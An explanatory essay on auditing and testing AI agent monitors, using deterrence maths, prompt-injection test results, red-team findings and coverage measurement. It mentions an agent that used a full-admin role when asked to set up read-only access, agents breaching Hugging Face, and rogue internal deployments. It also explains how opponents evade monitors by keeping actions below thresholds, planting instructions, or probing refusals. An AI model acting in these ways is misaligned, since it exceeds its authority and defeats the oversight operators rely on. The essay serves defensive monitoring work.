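For the company, let G be what an opponent gains from a harmful action that nobody detects, P what the opponent loses if caught, q the share of cleared actions that the company audits, and b the probability that an audit detects the harm. The action does not pay if

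(1 − q × b) × G − q × b × P ≤ 0

which gives

q ≥ G ÷ (b × (G + P))

The fare dodger gains €3 or loses €57 compared with buying a ticket, so P is 19 times G. If the ratio is the same and audits detect 90% of harmful actions, the company has to audit 1 ÷ (0.9 × 20), or 5.6%, of the actions it clears.

Tier 1 clears about 950,000 actions a day, so this means about 53,000 audits a day. The investigating agent uses 40 times as much compute as the reviewer model, which costs 2 cents per case, so using the agent for every audit would cost about 80 cents per case, or $42,000 a day. Using the reviewer instead would cost only $1,900 a day, even though the company would have to audit 10% of cleared actions, or 95,000 a day, because the reviewer catches only half of the harmful actions it audits. Those audits would also raise about 300 false alarms a day, which would take people 25 hours to check at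 five minutes each.

If the opponent can't predict what the reviewer will miss, only the product of q and b matters, so the frequent weak audit deters as well as the rare strong one. But if the reviewer always misses the action the opponent chooses, b is zero for that action and more audits by that reviewer won't help. The company should therefore give at least some of the audits to a different, stronger monitor.

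Either version catches very little accidental harm. Tier 1 clears five harmful actions a day, and the audits have a 5% chance of detecting each one, so they catch about one every four days. The audits are more effective against someone who has to act repeatedly, such as a thief who copies a database a little at a time. After 20 actions, the chance of at least one detection is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

#### Random, and announced

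An opponent must not be able to tell which actions will be audited. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the actual rate of checks was roughly the recommended rate under his formula. He attributes the shortfall partly to the checks not being really random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

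A company does better to make its audit rate public. If everyone complies, an inspector is tempted to save money by inspecting less, which makes breaking the rules worthwhile again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, while the other side can count how many are left. If the inspector publicly commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then breaks them at every opportunity. A company should therefore draw its audits from the whole day's traffic and not stop when it reaches a daily quota. It should also be slow to cut the rate after a month with few violations, since the audits may be the reason there were so few.

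The audit rate should also rise with an action's value to an opponent. If deleting a database were worth ten times as much as the typical harmful action and the penalty stayed the same, the company would have to audit 38% of the database commands it clears.

#### When there is nothing to fear

With no penalty, P is zero and the required audit rate is 1 ÷ b, or 111% when b is 0.9, so no amount of auditing can deter a single irreversible act by someone who doesn't mind being caught afterwards. Haphuriwat and colleagues (2011) reached a similar result in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*. In their model, inspecting only some containers may be enough if the attacker faces a credible threat of severe retaliation. Otherwise, the country probably has to inspect all of them. A later paper, *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear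 Weapons*, notes that an attacker may not believe a threat made in advance.

An attacker on the internet faces modest penalties. A company can close an account or cancel stolen credentials, which does little to deter someone who can easily get more. An employee who misuses an agent could lose their job, so audits should work much better against insiders. For an agent with aims of its own, the penalty might be retraining or withdrawal from use, but nobody knows how much such an agent would care about either. An overeager agent doesn't weigh gains against penalties.

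An audit may also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements under which the inspector has to detect a violation within a critical time. For a leaked password, that might be minutes. Actions that are both irreversible and valuable to an opponent therefore need a strong check before they run. The company can afford this if irreversible actions are as rare as in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, where they made up less than 1% of actions.

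### Making the weak spot harder to use

Scoring whole sessions may catch an opponent who keeps every action below the threshold, because the actions can still form a pattern. Suppose ten actions are each twice as likely to appear in a harmful session as in a harmless one. None would justify a block on its own. But if the signs are independent, they multiply the odds of harm by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, which raises a 1% probability of harm to about 91%. Real signs overlap, so the actual increase would be smaller. Most of the compute goes to reading. At 55,000 tokens per session, reading each of the company's 9,000 daily sessions just once takes about half a billion tokens a day. The monitor would also need to read the session before important steps such as a merge.

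**Giving tiers different inputs** can make it less likely that the same text misleads them all. To get past auto mode, for example, a planted instruction has to get past the probe that scans what the agent reads, and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier, which isn't shown the instruction, labels as safe and in line with the user's wishes. If two tiers each miss 10% of attacks and either can block, 1% of attacks get past both when the tiers fail independently, but up to 10% do when the same text misleads both. Auto mode's probe only adds a warning, so it gives less protection than a tier that blocks. The drawback of different inputs, which Anthropic accepts, is that each tier has less information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

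A company can withhold the agent's explanations from its monitors. A hijacked agent, or one with its own goal, writes its own explanations, so they are the part of the record that an opponent can shape most easily. Withholding them lowers recall whenever they would have exposed the agent, unless the company runs a second pass that includes them.

**Stopping after repeated denials.** If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, an opponent with 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the session stops after three denials in a row, the chance falls to 27%. Trębacz and colleagues say one reason for Auto-review's limit is to make it less likely that an agent games the reviewer. The limit sometimes interrupts honest agents too, and an opponent who can start another session gets a fresh set of attempts unless the company also counts denials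 per account. Giving a reason with each denial helps honest agents, but an opponent can also learn something about the reviewer from it. In OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

Keeping thresholds private forces an opponent to leave a wider margin or risk a flag. But anyone who can see which actions are refused learns a little about the threshold each time, so secrecy mostly delays an opponent and works best with a limit on denials. Secrecy also makes refusals harder for users to understand and mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Neither of the two deployed coding reviewers depends much on it. Auto mode prints its default rules on request, and OpenAI has published Auto-review's code. An operator can publish the rules and still keep its own thresholds and selection of audits private.

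### Testing deployed reviewers with planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection, and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

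| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The zero in the first row is less informative about auto mode than it looks. If the second row covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most two attacks to prevent. Most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what a reviewer can add. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720, a drop of about 70%. The remaining 42 are still far more than one might expect from the 99.3% recall OpenAI measured on its main synthetic injection cases, though the two tests differ in many ways.

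The ten runs of a scenario are also not independent. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, zero successes would make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, there are effectively only 72 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

There are other reasons not to read the table as a ranking of the two products. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both agents, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against either reviewer. The test therefore measured average performance on a fixed set of attacks, which can be much better than performance against an attacker who studies one particular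 system.

Red teams have got past both deployed reviewers. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and within weeks of the Trajectory Labs results, a security researcher reported an attack on auto mode that usually worked (relayed in Willison, 2026). Willison agrees with the researcher that people should run unattended agents in a sandbox, limit their network access and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. These limits still apply when a reviewer makes a mistake. They also reduce G, what an opponent gains by getting past the reviewer, so the company needs fewer audits to deter attacks.

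## How can a developer tell whether a cascade works?

Anthropic reports that auto mode has blocked some alarming actions inside the company. In one case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. Such catches show that a monitor is useful, but not how much it misses. People notice false alarms because they interrupt work, but when the first tier clears a harmful action, nobody looks at it again, and the miss leaves no record unless the damage is obvious.

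The hypothetical company could therefore have a poor first tier without knowing it. Suppose its agents perform 100 harmful actions a day and tier 1 catches 95% of them. Now suppose they perform 190 and tier 1 catches half. In both cases tier 1 flags 95 harmful actions, tier 2 upholds about 86 of those flags, and the company's records look the same. But tier 1 misses 5 harmful actions a day in the first case and 95 in the second.

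A long period without serious alerts is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's monitor found nothing at the highest severity level in five months of internal coding sessions, which could mean either that nothing that severe happened or that the monitor couldn't recognize it.

### Auditing what the cascade cleared

A developer can find misses most directly by having a stronger monitor or a person check a random sample of cleared actions. The same random audits that deter opponents can do this, but measuring very rare harm takes many of them.

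Suppose the company audits n cleared actions and finds no harm. If a share r of all cleared actions were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small r gives

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a company audits a random sample of 3,000 actions that tier 1 cleared and finds none harmful, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of cleared actions are harmful. Tier 1 clears about 950,000 actions a day, so it could still be missing 950 harmful ones, ten times as many as it catches. The audits would show only that tier 1's recall is at least 9%. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean audits, which would mean at most 9.5 missed actions a day and a recall of at least 91%.

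Even a good first tier will often fail this test. In the example, about 1 in 190,000 cleared actions is harmful, so a sample of 300,000 would contain 1.6 harmful actions on average, and would contain none only about one time in five. A single harmful action would raise the limit to about 1 in 63,000. The company would need about 2.2 million audits to have an 80% chance of establishing a limit of 1 in 100,000.

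All these figures assume that the auditor never misses anything. The company's reviewer model, which costs 2 cents per action, catches only half of the harmful actions that tier 1 clears. The company would therefore have to spend $12,000 auditing 600,000 actions to get the same assurance as from 300,000 perfect audits. The reviewer would also flag about 1,900 harmless actions, and people would need nearly 160 hours to check them at five minutes each. The company could spread the work over a few months, but it can pool the results only while its agents, monitors and tasks stay roughly the same.

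Auditing the actions that tier 2 clears finds mistakes far more often than auditing those that tier 1 clears. Tier 2 receives 95 harmful actions a day and wrongly clears 9.5 of them, nearly twice as many as tier 1 misses. These are mixed with only 48,000 harmless actions, so an auditor who catches every mistake would need about 5,000 checks to find one, compared with 190,000 for tier 1. The auditor has to be better than tier 2, or at least make different mistakes.

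#### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

The company can also get more from its audits of tier 1 by using the scores. A harmful action that tier 1 clears is more likely to have scored just below the threshold than far below it. Suppose that four of the five missed actions each day are among the 50,000 cleared actions with the highest scores. With 20,000 audits a day, the company could divide them like this:

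| Cleared actions | Per day | Audited | Weight of each harmful action found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| All the rest | 900,000 | 10,000 | 90 |

The weight is one divided by the chance of an audit. An auditor checks one in five of the actions near the threshold, so each harmful one it finds there stands for five. The company estimates the total number of missed actions by adding up the weights:

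estimated misses = 5 × finds near the threshold + 90 × finds elsewhere

This estimate is right on average wherever the harm is, provided that every cleared action has some chance of being audited. It is also more precise if most of the harm is near the threshold, in which case a uniform sample would need about 43,000 audits a day to match it. It is still rough, because finding one harmful action far below the threshold adds 90 to the estimate. After a month, the company's estimate would be about 150 missed actions, with a standard deviation of 56.

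The scores can reduce the number of audits much further if the company only wants an upper limit on missed actions and is willing to assume where they score. Suppose it is confident that at least 80% of missed actions score just below the threshold. Then 20,000 clean audits in that band limit the rate there to 0.015%, or 7.5 actions a day, and the total to about 9.4 a day. That total is about 1 in 100,000 actions, a limit that would otherwise take 300,000 audits to establish.

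This result depends mostly on the assumption. The company would have to base it on the scores that known harmful actions receive, and a new kind of harm may score far lower. Weighted sampling therefore works well for estimating familiar misses with few audits, but setting a limit that also covers unfamiliar misses still takes hundreds of thousands of audits drawn from the bulk of cleared traffic.

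### Tests with known harmful actions

Because audits find so few harmful actions, developers also run the cascade on actions they already know to be harmful and count how many it catches. These actions can come from past incidents, staged cases planted in real work, or attacks that people or models devise.

**Recorded incidents** are the most realistic test cases. If users reported 40 harmful actions last year and the cascade had flagged 36 of them, its recall was 90% on the harm that users notice. Its recall was probably lower on other harm, since an action that is obvious to a user is often obvious to a monitor too. Replaying an incident becomes less informative once the developers have changed a monitor in response to it, because the replay then mostly tests whether that fix works.

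Companies also have few incidents to replay. Auto mode's 9 misses in 52 real cases, for example, leave a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range contains every rate p for which the observed 17.3% would not be surprising:

|0.173 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 52)

Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either way would take some 600 cases.

With so few cases, it is also hard to tell whether a new version is better. Suppose an update catches three of the nine missed actions and loses none of the others. The miss rate falls from 17% to 12%, but if the update had only changed the results of borderline cases at random, all three changes would be improvements one time in eight.

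**Planted cases** can be much more numerous. The tester inserts a harmful step into a real session and checks whether the cascade flags it. Apollo Research notes that developing monitors requires a nearly unlimited supply of reliably labeled sessions, preferably from sources that testers can refresh as agents change. A planted step comes with a label, but it may not fit the work around it. An agent that spends an hour fixing tests and suddenly uploads a password file is easier to spot than one whose mistake grew out of the task. Recall may therefore be higher on planted cases than on real ones.

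The great advantage of synthetic attacks is that they can test everything that happens after a flag. A flag prevents nothing if it waits in a queue all weekend or a tired reviewer closes it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that companies report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time to detection. If 80% of synthetic attacks reach a reviewer and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the company's recall on them is 72%, regardless of the monitor's recall in laboratory tests.

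Synthetic attacks can make a monitor's miss rate look too low or too high. When a model writes hundreds of examples of data theft, many will be variations on the same obvious story. Auto mode missed far fewer synthetic leaks than real overeager actions, though the two sets also covered different kinds of harm. When testers design attacks around a monitor's weaknesses, the miss rate will probably be higher than in ordinary traffic. More cases narrow the confidence interval but don't correct either bias.

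A developer should therefore keep the results from these sources separate. An average over 52 real cases and 1,000 synthetic ones almost entirely reflects the synthetic ones.

### What an outside test of auto mode found

Developers who test their own monitor tend to think of the attacks it already handles. Anthropic therefore had Apollo Research test auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The attacks covered a broad range of failures, including data theft and threats to safety.

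Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with recommendations, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo Research then retested it, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On these held-out attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

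The held-out attacks are the most convincing part of the result, because a developer can always block the particular attacks it has been shown. The overall figure mixes them with attacks that Anthropic had used to make its improvements. If the old classifier also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it missed 120 out of every 1,000. The new one would still miss 60 of those 120, plus about 18 of the 880 that the old one caught, for a miss rate of 7.8%. The improvement on unseen attacks seems real, though perhaps slightly smaller than the overall improvement.

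Because the classifier already caught most attacks, newly missing 2% of those cancelled out nearly a third of the gain. A developer who retested only the attacks that had previously got through would not have noticed this loss.

Anthropic did not say how many attacks the sets contained, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the testers designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 12% and 7% figures are therefore much more useful for comparing two versions of auto mode than for predicting how many harmful actions get through.

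Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises questions about how to score such a test. Suppose an agent writes a dangerous script in one step and runs it ten minutes later. A monitor that blocks the second step has prevented the harm, but it would be scored as a miss if the test only counts blocking the first. Blocking early causes more false alarms, while waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. It can also be unclear whether a user has authorized an action, especially in tasks that run for days. Testers have to settle such questions before the test, because two testers could agree on everything a monitor did and still report different miss rates.

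Apollo Research plans to repeat these tests periodically, for example when a company releases a new version of a monitor or when models become more dangerous. That makes more sense than testing only before a new model's release, because companies often update their monitors at other times.

### Traffic that no monitor sees

Every test so far measures recall on actions that reach the cascade. Some actions may never reach it, perhaps because someone started an agent with an old configuration or because a research team uses tools that nobody connected to the monitor. Overall recall is therefore

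overall recall = share of harmful actions monitored × recall on those actions

The hypothetical company's cascade has a recall of 85.5%. With 99.9% coverage, overall recall is 85.4%, but with 75% coverage it is only 64%. At 75% coverage, connecting the remaining agents would help more than any improvement to the monitors.

The system that Tarre described in March 2026 covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but coverage in the formula is the share of harmful actions that are monitored. The two shares are equal only if harm is as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic. If the remaining 0.1% contained a fifth of the harmful actions, coverage of harm would be 80%, and the example's overall recall would drop to 68%. Unmonitored traffic may well be riskier, since it probably includes experiments and unusual setups. The 99.9% figure also excludes agents doing anything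 other than coding.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much it can matter whether a monitor is running. The agents involved were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI was not running its monitoring of written reasoning on them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the monitor could have detected the danger, and OpenAI was unprotected only because it hadn't switched the monitor on.

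OpenAI's statement is also a test on a recorded incident, with the usual weakness that OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it made the comparison. It had also expanded its monitoring since the incident. Early detection of an attack that lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents is also easier than detecting a single bad command. Still, more than a day is a wide margin, and it strengthens the case for better coverage.

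Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that an outside review found only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The article adds that METR has not evaluated the fixes OpenAI says it has made.

A company can't measure coverage from the monitor's own log, because unmonitored actions don't appear there. It needs a separate count, such as the record of every request that the model servers keep for allocating costs. If that record shows 1,000,000 actions in a day and the monitor's log shows 940,000 verdicts, 60,000 actions went unchecked. The company can then look up which teams and tools they came from. It should also count checks that timed out or crashed, since those actions were eligible for monitoring but never got a verdict.

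### Who checks the monitors?

OpenAI checks its internal monitoring with tests on known attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. These methods complement each other fairly well. The tests supply enough harmful cases to compare versions of a monitor, audits can turn up kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to test for, and red-teamers look for weaknesses that the other two methods wouldn't find by chance.

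The results also matter for judging the models being monitored. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and internal use among the company's methods for judging how well its models behave. If a monitor misses half of the misconduct, the measured rate will be half the true rate. OpenAI also uses fixed tests and adversarial audits, which should make it less dependent on any one monitor.

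But a company that audits itself chooses the sample, decides what counts as harm and has a commercial interest in releasing the product. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They name the monitoring of internal agents as one of three areas to cover first, and recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A quarter is a reasonable period for the audits described above, and 300,000 checks over 90 days come to about 3,300 a day.

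monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six specific claims for such evaluators to verify. Three of them are:

- **Coverage:** monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.
- **Capability:** the monitors would detect a *rogue internal deployment*, in which an AI operates inside the company outside its control.
- **Trust:** the company can trust the monitors themselves.

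Each claim requires different evidence. An evaluator can check coverage by comparing two independent counts of traffic, and a single unmonitored team would disprove the claim. Capability is harder to check because rogue deployments are rare, so the tests have to rely mostly on staged ones. Catching all of 100 varied staged deployments would limit the miss rate to about 3%, but only for rogue deployments like those tested. Trust may be the hardest to establish, since a monitor that would cover for the agent could still behave well in every test. The proposal covers whether the company would notice an agent that undermined its monitor and disclose the incident properly, but it leaves out sandboxes and checks that block actions, so a company could satisfy all six claims and still fail to prevent harm.

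The idea of testing claims comes from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Testing claims is more practical than a general review because an evaluator can disprove a specific claim such as "monitors run in every internal setting" in an afternoon, while "we monitor our agents" is too vague to disprove. Apollo Research warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. Apollo Research also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, so it has both experience and a commercial interest in the field.

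A first trial is under way. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or control, and examine whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. That explanation may be as important as the findings, because a report of no misses means very little unless readers know how many cleared actions the evaluators saw and who chose them.
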